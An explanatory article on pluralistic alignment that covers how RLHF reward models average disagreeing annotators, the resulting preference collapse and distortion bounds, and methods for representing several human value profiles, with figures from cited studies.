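# Learning several human value profiles from behavioural data for language models

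## Background: preferences, values and what a language model is trained on

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then tune it on human judgements so that its answers suit the people who use it. The usual tuning method combines everyone's judgements into one score, even when people disagree. Some researchers would rather give the model several separate descriptions of what different people care about. Some would also like to learn those descriptions from what people do (what they watch, click on or buy) instead of from judgements they are paid to make.

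### How developers tune a model on human judgements

After its initial training, a language model does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces George W. Bush's name and then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, a tuned model, gives only the name and the dates in office.

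The standard way to get from the first behaviour to the second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the form that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train the model to imitate thousands of well-written answers. Next, annotators read a prompt and two of the model's answers and mark the better one, which produces a pairwise label. The developers use many of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

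A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the labels to the scores:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x and y are two answers to the same prompt, r(x) and r(y) are their scores, and σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Developers fit the model by looking for the scores that make the labels they collected as probable as possible. This means maximising the average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the labels, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out.

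The function r has no input for the person judging. If 70% of the labels favour x, the best-fitting gap in reward between x and y is about 0.85. The gap is the same whether seven annotators in ten firmly prefer x and three firmly prefer y, or all ten are unsure and each picks x 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels of people who disagree therefore averages their preferences and loses the minority's. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this treats variation between people as noise when it is information.

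The last step needs a brake. A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that chases the score too hard ends up with answers that score well and read badly. So developers maximise

average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model being tuned, π_ref is the model it started as, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the first have moved from those of the second. The weight τ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution: the ideal tuned model gives each answer y with a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ). Take two answers that the starting model gives equally often, one of which scores 1 point higher. With τ = 1 the tuned model gives the better one 2.7 times as often as the other. With τ = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. A modest lead in score can turn into a near-monopoly, depending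 on a number that the developers pick.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, has the same objective but trains the language model directly on the pairwise labels, without a separate reward model.

As of 2026, developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and this training takes a growing share of the computing power. Lambert describes what is left to RLHF as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People agree much less on tone, advice and politics than on arithmetic, so where training relies on human judgement, it matters whose judgement it is.

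### A value, a preference, an opinion and an action

Annotators supply preferences between pieces of text. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, writers often treat these preferences as values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on "value alignment" and found that 79% neither define nor describe what a value is, while 82% use preferences as a stand-in. The 82% partly reflects the sample, which the team drew from papers that cite four founding works, three of them about learning from human preferences or feedback. The 79% depends on a judgement on which the readers agreed with each other about 75% of the time. Still, treating preferences as values is clearly common, and it causes problems when anyone tries to learn values from behaviour.

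Consider a woman who says she cares about the climate and who flies often.

Her concern for the climate is a value, if it is sincere. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes values as desirable goals that motivate action and are not tied to particular actions or situations. She also values being a good daughter, and her mother lives 1,500 kilometres away.

She also prefers the morning flight to the fourteen-hour train. A preference is a ranking of options, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* how little information that gives. The ranking doesn't include her reasons, and people use the word "preference" for at least three different things: a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better. The traveller might be disposed to book the flight, hate being on it, and think on reflection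 that she should have taken the train.

When someone tells a pollster that the government should tax flights more heavily, that answer is a stated opinion. It concerns one specific policy, it depends on how the pollster worded the question, and the person gives up nothing by answering.

Her action was to book six return flights last year, which the airline has on record. The fares, the timetable and the lack of a night train influenced that choice, and none of these is a fact about what she cares about.

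A pairwise label is most like a stated opinion, because the annotator reports which of two answers is better and is usually unaffected by either.

Real travellers behave much like this one. Alcock, White and Taylor (2017), in *‘Green’ on the ground but not in the air*, used two large UK datasets, weighted to represent the whole population. They found that environmental attitudes were related to household behaviour, but not to whether people took flights outside work or how far they flew. Kroesen (2013) also found no significant correlation between flying and general environmental awareness. People's reasons for flying varied, and those over 30 were much more likely than younger people to cite both necessity and indulgence or fatalism. How much an action reveals about someone's values therefore depends heavily on the action. Anyone trying to infer concern for the climate would have learned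 almost nothing from flight bookings, but something from household habits.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then decides. For our traveller, the train is better for the climate and the plane gives her more time with her mother. She weighs the two and makes a booking, but someone who had never considered the climate could have made the same one. The weighing may also be inconclusive, because two options can be good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equal either. A single score cannot represent this, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

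*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists further problems with inferring values from preferences. People's choices reveal their preferences only among the options they had, and the method treats an addict's choices as authentic wishes.

### Profiles of people and profiles of groups

A value profile is a representation of what a person or group cares about, which a model can use to predict or guide answers. It may be a text, a set of scores on named values, or a learned vector, which is a list of unlabelled numbers produced by training. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, uses the term more narrowly for a short text describing one person's underlying values, inferred from that person's ratings. For the traveller it might read: "Worried about climate change and in favour of collective measures; puts family first; resents being lectured about her own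 trips."

It matters whether a profile describes a person or a group. You can check a personal profile against that person's next choice, but a group profile can be right on average while fitting nobody. If half of a neighbourhood wants cars banned and the other half wants the streets left alone, the profile "lukewarm about banning cars" describes the neighbourhood's average but none of its residents.

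A model can also predict a population's average correctly while being wrong about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two equal-sized groups in which 80% and 20% of people choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% for the whole population, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

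Groups can be either segments or hidden groups. A segment is a part of the population that researchers define in advance by age, gender or region. A hidden group is a cluster of people with similar preferences that a method finds in the data without using group labels. Sorensen clustered raters by their value profiles and found that the clusters predicted ratings far better than demographic groupings of the same size. This is evidence against assuming that people of the same age and sex share a profile, but segments can still be useful because they are often the only group information in the data.

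### Three things a model can do with disagreement

Sorensen and colleagues defined three aims for how a model should use good profiles of the people it serves, and most later work has kept them. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the aims with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of reasonable views. It would explain that some people want a broad expansion, others want an expansion with exemptions, and others want to keep access as it is, and it would give the case for each. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers meet this standard, and careless decisions produce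 false balance.

Steerable pluralism means following a specified view. If asked to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model might support the expansion only with guaranteed exemptions for them, and it would keep to that priority throughout its answer. If the instruction is "answer as a pensioner would", the answer has to move towards what pensioners actually think. A model can easily move towards a caricature instead, so a change in the answer isn't enough to show success.

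Distributional pluralism means matching how often each view occurs in a population. In Wu and Bodhwani's made-up figures, 50% of people favour the broad expansion, 30% favour exemptions and 20% favour the status quo. A model asked the question many times should give the three answers in those proportions. This suits a model that stands in for survey respondents, but it is a strange way to advise anyone, because a resident who asks once gets one of the three views at random. The model also gives widespread but harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Developers must first decide which population to match, such as only the people who live on those streets or also the commuters who drive through.

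Writers disagree about how to classify tailoring a model to a single user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism, with the user's values as the view the model follows. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting one person well is no evidence that a model represents the disagreement among many people. Their point about evidence holds under either classification and matters more than the label.

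### Two separate proposals

The first proposal is to keep several value profiles instead of one average. The second is to learn values from action data, meaning records of what people did rather than judgements collected to train a model. The two are often combined, but a developer can adopt either one alone.

| | One average | Several profiles |
|---|---|---|
| **People's judgements** | Standard RLHF | A profile for each rater, as in Sorensen |
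| **Action data** | One reward model fitted to everybody's pooled clicks | ALPHA, which trains models on the audiences of advertisements |

The first is a response to disagreement, and the second to how few people do the judging and how artificial the task is. Of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read, only 29 gave the number of raters, mostly below 100. The InstructGPT paper, which they quote, acknowledges that its procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Records of behaviour cover far more people, who were making choices for their own reasons.

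Collecting behavioural data from more people and learning several value profiles solve different problems. Pooling a billion clicks into one score still hides minority preferences, and detailed profiles of forty annotators still cover only those forty people.

Almost the same mathematics works for actions as for labels. The Bradley–Terry formula is the two-option case of a more general choice model, which gives the probability of each action from the values of the person acting. In the version that AI researchers use most, the probability of choosing c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is how much the person expects to value c and β sets how consistently she picks the option she expects to value most. When the action is a purchase, the item she bought takes the place of the winning answer, and the items she saw but didn't buy take the place of the losing ones.

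Labels and actions also require different assumptions. A developer who uses labels has to trust that the annotators' judgements can represent other people's. A developer who uses actions has to know what options each person had and believe that people generally choose what they value. Wu and Bodhwani warn that "engagement is not necessarily endorsement", and the frequent flyer is an example of this. If a developer makes both changes at once and gets a better model, they still have to find out which change caused the improvement.

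## How one averaged reward model loses minority preferences

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer x, 30% prefer answer y, and all of them are sure. As before, the fitted reward model scores x about 0.85 higher than y, which is ln(0.7/0.3). That gap still converts back into a 70/30 split, so the fit itself doesn't lose the minority's preference. The loss happens in the steps before and after the fit.

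### Tuning turns a majority into a near-monopoly

If the starting model produces x and y equally often, applying the tuning formula from the previous section to that gap gives the tuned model odds of x over y equal to (7/3)^(1/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Penalty weight τ | Odds of x over y | How often the model gives y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
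| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 30 to 1 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 4,780 to 1 | 0.02% |

Only a weight of 1 reproduces the population's split between x and y. At 0.1, a user would have to ask about 4,800 times to see y once. Even if the starting model had given y 99 times as often as x, a weight of 0.1 would still leave x ahead by 48 to 1. A narrow majority dominates only at a lower weight. With a 51/49 split, the model gives x 60% of the time at a weight of 0.1 and 98% of the time at 0.01.

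*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls this amplification of the majority preference "preference collapse".

### A choice doesn't show how much someone cares

In this example, the two groups also differ in how strongly they prefer one answer. The majority values x at 1 and y at 0.9, so they would be almost as happy with y. The minority values x at 0 and y at 1. On average, x is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70, and y is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93. If the aim is to do the most good on average, the model should give y. But 70% of the labels still favour x, because a label records which answer someone chose but not how strongly they preferred it.

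*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about other topics than the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out how to afford college.

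The same researchers proved that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others and is named after a voting rule that works the same way. The proof assumes unlimited labels, every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. The result holds because, at the best fit, the number of wins that the reward model predicts for each answer equals its actual number of wins, so an answer with more wins in total must have a higher score, whoever voted for it.

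With two answers, a Borda count is the same as majority rule. With more, how two answers rank against each other also depends on the other answers in the comparison. If we add two weak answers to the example, the majority could rank x first, y second and the weak answers last, while the minority could rank y first, the weak answers next and x last. Then x wins 70% of its comparisons with each of the other three. Answer y wins only 30% against x but 100% against each weak answer, for an average of 77%. The reward model now scores y above x, even though everyone's preference between the two is unchanged.

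A Borda count can also favour the minority, for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it also gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences. If everyone in the majority pretended to find y worse than the weak answers, y's average would drop to 30% and x would win again.

They also showed that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile across people's individual rankings. Someone who finds the best two answers nearly equal therefore has as much influence as someone who finds one wonderful and the other useless.

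The hidden difference can also lie in the instructions that annotators follow. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves, without marking which standard applied to each pair. They then used the models to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful output.

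| Labels used | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of its skill at judging helpfulness but lost much of its caution. The developers knew which standard each label followed, so they could have fitted two reward models and chosen how to combine them. When annotators disagree, the data rarely show which standard each label followed.

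### How large the loss can be

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved what they call an impossibility result for a single reward model. They assume that the population consists of a fixed number of groups, that each group's choices follow a Bradley–Terry reward of its own, and that labels are unlimited, so any error comes from disagreement and none from a shortage of data. They then compare two tuned models, one based on the pooled reward and one made for a single group, and score both with that group's own reward. The group's loss from pooling is at least

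C × ε × (1 − η) / τ²

Here η is the group's share of the labels and τ is the penalty weight, as before. C combines constants that describe the answers' features and the language model. The distinctness term, ε, is the distance between the group's preferences and those of a second group, minus the largest distance between that second group and any remaining group. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. The theorem applies when ε is above zero.

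The bound is larger for groups that are more distinct and for groups that supply fewer labels. In a 70/30 split, the minority's guaranteed loss is about 2.3 times the majority's (0.7/0.3). The bound also rises as developers weaken the penalty, in line with the table of weights above. Because η counts labels instead of people, developers can change it by collecting labels from more members of a small group.

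The theorem shows that one reward cannot serve every group perfectly, which is a weaker result than the word "impossibility" suggests. It compares the shared model with a model made for one group alone, and no single model can be best for two groups that want different things, however its developers combine the labels. The majority is guaranteed a loss too. The theorem leaves open whether some other way of building one shared model would do better.

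A demonstration in the same paper is more worrying than the theorem. Chakraborty and colleagues used film reviews to construct a majority that wanted positive text and hardly cared about length, and a minority that wanted concise text and didn't care about tone. A short, positive review would have suited both groups, but the model tuned on the single reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. The groups were artificial, but the result shows that a minority can lose out even when satisfying it would barely affect the majority.

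In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied whether tuning produces a high average value across all users, leaving aside fairness between groups. They divide the best average value any permitted model could reach by the average value of the model the method produces. Distortion is this ratio in the worst case over all possible populations, and a distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example above, a model that always gives x instead of y has a ratio of 0.93/0.70, or 1.33.

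In this version of the example, people can be inconsistent. Each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability σ(β × (value of x − value of y)), where β again stands for consistency. How often people waver now shows how much they care. At β = 5, people in the majority barely care and pick x only 62% of the time, while the minority picks y almost always. Answer x then gets 44% of all labels, and y rightly wins. As β rises, choices show less about how much people care, and once β passes about 9.2, the majority picks x reliably enough for x to win.

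Some of the loss is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This comes to 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The proof uses a population whose labels don't show which answer is best on average, however many are collected. At β = 5, for example, about 2.5% of people value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 97.5% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50/50, even though a is worth two and a half times as much on average as any other answer.

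Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues found that without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the expression above, which is 25 at β = 10. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. Their proof uses an answer c that most people love, that appears in nearly all comparisons, and that the starting model almost never writes. The scores of the other two answers, a and b, then depend almost entirely on how each does against c. A tiny minority that adores b can raise its score above that of a, which the majority mildly likes. The penalty keeps the tuned model from writing c, so the model writes b rather than a.

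That worst case depends on comparing answers that the starting model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues know of no exponential loss when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, but they leave the question open. Their bounds also describe the worst possible population, so they don't estimate how much a typical chatbot's users lose.

The analysis does well to separate two causes of distortion. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes, without assigning each answer a single score. Its distortion equals the unavoidable minimum, with or without the penalty. That minimum is due to information missing from the comparisons, and any further loss under RLHF is due to the single score.

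Anonymous pooling also loses the record of which choices came from the same person. When each user supplies two or more comparisons, a method could in principle use the pattern within one person's choices to find the answer that can't be seen in the 50/50 votes. Halpern and colleagues make a related point that once developers discard annotators' identities, infinitely many mixtures of people could have produced the same percentages. A developer who wants to know which groups exist has to record who gave which label or use information from another source.

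### What studies of real people have measured

Researchers have been comparing models with survey respondents for several years. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of survey questions, which Wu and Bodhwani list among the datasets that support comparisons by demographic group. But most people ask chatbots for help with things like letters and holidays, and seldom ask them poll questions.

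*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing and travel recommendations. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 requests with four answers to each, and picked a favourite answer for each request. One answer was the default output of Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers chose the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most requests concerned two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

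People's scores centred on "balanced", but in every country a substantial proportion leaned each way. The team then gave the same requests to 21 leading models and had another model, GPT-4o, classify the answers. GPT-4o was 80–91% accurate on the hand-picked answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular, self-expressive side. The region they occupied contained only 41% of the people's scores.

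The 41% figure probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. Each person's score is based on only a few choices per contrast, while each model's score averages over all the relevant requests, so chance alone would make people's scores vary more than models' scores. The study also compared finished models, so their uniformity could come from the original training text as well as from averaged rewards.

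Another finding of the study concerns the stage before anyone votes, and it doesn't have these problems. Developers usually get the answers for a comparison by sampling a model several times. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers this way, the set included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one with survival values 30%. In their example, someone tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some users would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four answers are secular, a religious user picks the best of them, and the label records a preference among secular answers.

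In the 70/30 example, this is the case where annotators are never shown y. Fitting a separate reward model for the 30% wouldn't help, because their labels contain no information about y. Zhang and colleagues found that four standard methods of steering or training a model all learned these values poorly from ordinary samples. This was true even on PRISM, an existing dataset with answers from 21 different models and demographically balanced annotators, so recruiting a diverse panel isn't enough if its members have too little to choose from.

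As a simple remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, and all four methods learned much better from the new sets. The team then used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, studied what happens to disagreement after people submit their ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each of them five answers that a model without safety training had written to prompts about gender. Participants rated every answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same answer gave different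 ratings in 85% of cases, though this includes differences as small as "agree" versus "strongly agree" on a five-point scale.

Some of the differences were between demographic or political groups. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than White participants', and conservatives' were 27% higher than liberals'. But people within each group also disagreed a lot. Agreement within groups on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

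When the researchers trained models on one group's ratings at a time, the differences carried over, but they were small. Across seven models, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. How the team combined the ratings mattered more:

| What the model learned from | Change in toxicity (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
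| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. However, keeping every rating had the advantage of about three times as much rating data, and the researchers describe no control for that. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, since both leave one rating per answer. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating and clearly better than majority voting. This is good evidence against majority voting, but it doesn't show that averaging is harmful.

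The study also doesn't show that minorities were happier with any of these models. The outcome measure was a toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini, and the team didn't ask the raters afterwards which model they preferred. Every row describes a single shared model, so the results compare ways to merge people's ratings into one model but don't test whether merging them is a good idea.

### The case for averaging

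Averaging is defensible partly because some disagreement is noise. People misread questions, get tired and click the wrong button. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled labels rank answers by their true average value if people's deviations from that average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary carelessness fits these conditions quite well.

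People's values vary more for divisive answers than for others. In the 70/30 example, their values for x are either 0.3 above the average or 0.7 below it, while their values for y are never more than 0.07 from the average. The deviations are also correlated, because the same people who dislike x like y. Ali and colleagues' data suggest that disagreement comes from both carelessness and differing values. The differences between groups are too regular to be pure carelessness, but the large disagreements within groups could come from either source. Having raters judge the same answer twice, some weeks apart, would help to distinguish the two, but the study didn't do this.

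Pooling also gives developers more data for each estimate. Halpern and colleagues warn that very small groups may lack enough labels to train on, and Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about surveys that divide people by age, gender and religion at once. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that a group's true preference for x is 3 percentage points away from the whole population's. An estimate from n of the group's own labels has a typical error of about √(0.25/n), so the group needs around 280 labels before its own estimate is more accurate than the pooled one. If the difference is 30 points, three labels are enough. Averaging is therefore sensible for small groups that differ slightly from everyone else, but it does the most damage to groups that differ a lot, which also need the fewest labels of their own.

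Wu and Bodhwani accept that aggregation can be useful when a system must choose a single action, and Halpern and colleagues think the assumption of shared standards may hold for safety. Favouring x also gives more users their preferred answer if the model knows nothing about who is asking. Always giving x does so for 70% of users, while giving x and y in a 70/30 ratio does so for only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%.

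This is a good argument for giving one answer, but a weaker one for choosing it by averaging everybody's labels, because a pooled score doesn't retain enough information about the disagreement to choose a compromise well. A developer who knew about both groups and how much each cared would also give one answer, y, which has an average value of 0.93. For the film reviews, the answer would be short and cheerful.

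Developers may not be able to get that knowledge. Separate reward models would show them that the two groups disagree, and on which answers, but not directly that the minority cares ten times as much. The gap between two answers' fitted rewards reflects the difference in their value to a person multiplied by how consistently that person chooses, so a group that picks y every time may care intensely or may just choose consistently. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the same consistency, β, for everyone. Even where developers can measure strong feelings, they have reason to be cautious about them, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

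## How differing values are kept as separate profiles

To keep a minority's preferences from being lost in an average, developers share most of the system between users and store only a small profile for each one. They could instead fit a separate reward model to every person, but Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) point out in *PAL* that each model would need a lot of data from its one user and couldn't predict anyone else's preferences.

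### Demographic labels

A demographic profile starts with a form on which someone gives their age, gender, ethnicity or political party. The developer stores the answers as text, adds them to the prompt and tells the model to answer with such a person in mind. This takes almost no effort and can be used for people who have never rated anything.

Giving a model the user's demographic details achieves very little in most tests. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) measured how closely the values expressed in a model's advice followed the user's own ranking of values. On its scale, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An unmodified model scored 0.131, and adding the user's age, gender, party and ethnicity raised this to 0.133.

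In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to reproduce how Reddit users split over moral dilemmas. They gave the model a different age and gender for each answer, drawn from what the users had reported about themselves. On average, the model's split still differed from the users' by about 28 percentage points. OpenAI's models were closer, at 25 points, without being given an age or gender.

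Political party is an exception, at least for political questions, because people choose a party partly for their opinions. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) found that demographic details hardly helped to predict how people rate toxic or hateful text. They helped a lot in predicting answers to a survey of American opinions, because they included political affiliation.

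### Questionnaire scores

Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask people about their values directly. The refined version of Schwartz's theory lists 19 basic values, including tradition, achievement, protecting nature and caring for people close to you. The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures them with 57 short descriptions of people, and the respondent rates from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to her. Her score for a value is her average rating on its items minus her average rating across all the values. The profile is meant to record her priorities, and without the subtraction, someone who rates everything high would seem to care about everything.

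Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected such profiles from 959 people in the United States and selected 152 that differed as much as possible. They also had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. Their system selects which of the 19 values to include in the prompt for the model that gives the advice. Another model first rates how relevant each value is to the request, r, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies this by the user's score, u. The prompt lists the two values with the highest products as priorities, and up to two relevant values with negative scores as ones to play down.

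Suppose the woman who flies often asks whether she should keep flying to see her mother. With some invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Value | Her score u | Relevance r | u × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting nature | +1.1 | 1 | +1.1 |
| Caring for people close to her | +0.9 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Tradition | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasure | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The prompt would tell the model to prioritise nature and her family, and to give little weight to how pleasant the journey is.

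The researchers combined this prompt with two ways of changing the model itself. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes, and the pattern comes from comparing texts that do and don't express a value. LoRA adapters are small add-ons to the model's weights. The team trained one for each value, using direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers of which only one expressed the value. These are the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

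| What the system used | Match with the user's values | Logic of the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographic labels | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 scores in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Two priorities in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Two priorities plus activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Two priorities plus LoRA adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The model did better with the shorter prompt than with the full list of 19 scores, even though the list contains everything in the shorter prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern (0.214 against 0.354). The gains were uneven, and users who put power, status or achievement first got a weaker match under every method. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these priorities conflict with the cautious, prosocial tendencies of the underlying models.

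The size of the improvement is uncertain because a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which values each answer expressed. When 51 people rated a sample of answers on a six-point scale, they gave the prioritised values 4.62 for personalised advice and 4.44 for ordinary advice. The difference is real but hard to notice. Language models also often disagree on such judgements. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several models to rate how strongly texts support or oppose a value, from −10 to 10, and the models disagreed about the sign for 48% of the texts. Having the models rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the same rater for every method, so its biases are more likely to have affected the size of the gaps between methods than their order.

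The score also rises whenever an answer expresses the values in the user's questionnaire, whether or not she thinks the advice is good. The researchers chose not to ask users whether the advice reflected their values, because a user's reaction would depend on everything else about the answer as well as its alignment.

Few people will fill in a 57-item questionnaire before using a chatbot. Kim and colleagues instead derive scores from texts that a person or group has written. On one set of survey questions about religion, steering Microsoft's Phi-4 with such profiles raised its accuracy at predicting answers from 44.5% to 57.4%.

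### Written profiles

Sorensen and colleagues use two language models, an encoder and a decoder, to write and test value profiles. The encoder reads some of a person's ratings and writes a description of the values that might explain them. The decoder reads that description and a question from the rest of the person's data, then gives a probability for each rating the person could have chosen. The decoder gets no other information about the person, so any improvement in its predictions must come from the description.

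The team trained only the decoder, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and left the encoder (Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main results) unchanged. Training both might have improved the predictions, but the encoder could then have learned to write phrases that look like values but encode something else for the decoder. The team trained on data from half of the raters and tested on data from the other half, using five random splits.

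To compare profiles of different kinds, Sorensen and colleagues measure how much each one improves the decoder's predictions:

information in a profile = average loss without it − average loss with it

The loss for one rating is −log p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the rating the person actually chose. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The following figures are made up to show how the measure works:

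| What the decoder is told | Probability of the actual rating | Loss | Information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.69 | – | – |
| Her past ratings | 70% | 0.36 | 0.34 | 100% |
| Her written profile | 64% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Her demographics | 52% | 0.65 | 0.04 | 12% |

The actual results had the same order. Past ratings predicted best, then written profiles, then demographics, except on the American opinion survey, where demographics beat the written profiles. On the four largest datasets, the written profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the ratings they came from. This percentage is relative to what one decoder could extract from a few ratings, so it doesn't mean that a paragraph captures 70% of someone's values. One of the four datasets contains moral judgements made from the standpoint of particular values, rights and duties, and the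 team treated each of these, rather than a person, as a rater.

The argument for storing text profiles instead of past ratings, even if the ratings predict best, is that people can read and correct the text. To test whether the decoder used the profiles sensibly, the team took a question and the two profiles (out of 100) whose predictions differed most, and asked Gemini to match each prediction to its profile. For example, on the question of whether skipping a vaccine is moral, one profile put the collective good first and the other put individual liberty first. Gemini matched them correctly in 80–96% of cases, depending on the dataset. This was an easy version of the test, because the pairs were as different as possible, and a language model did the matching instead of the people whom the profiles would affect.

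The same method can sort people into hidden groups. Sorensen and colleagues started with 100 written profiles, computed how well each would predict each rater's known ratings, and searched for the small set that predicted best when each rater was matched to the most suitable profile in it. Two shared profiles preserved 51% of the information that all the past ratings gave for the American opinion survey, and 60% for toxicity ratings. With eight shared profiles, predictions for both were about as good as with a profile for each person.

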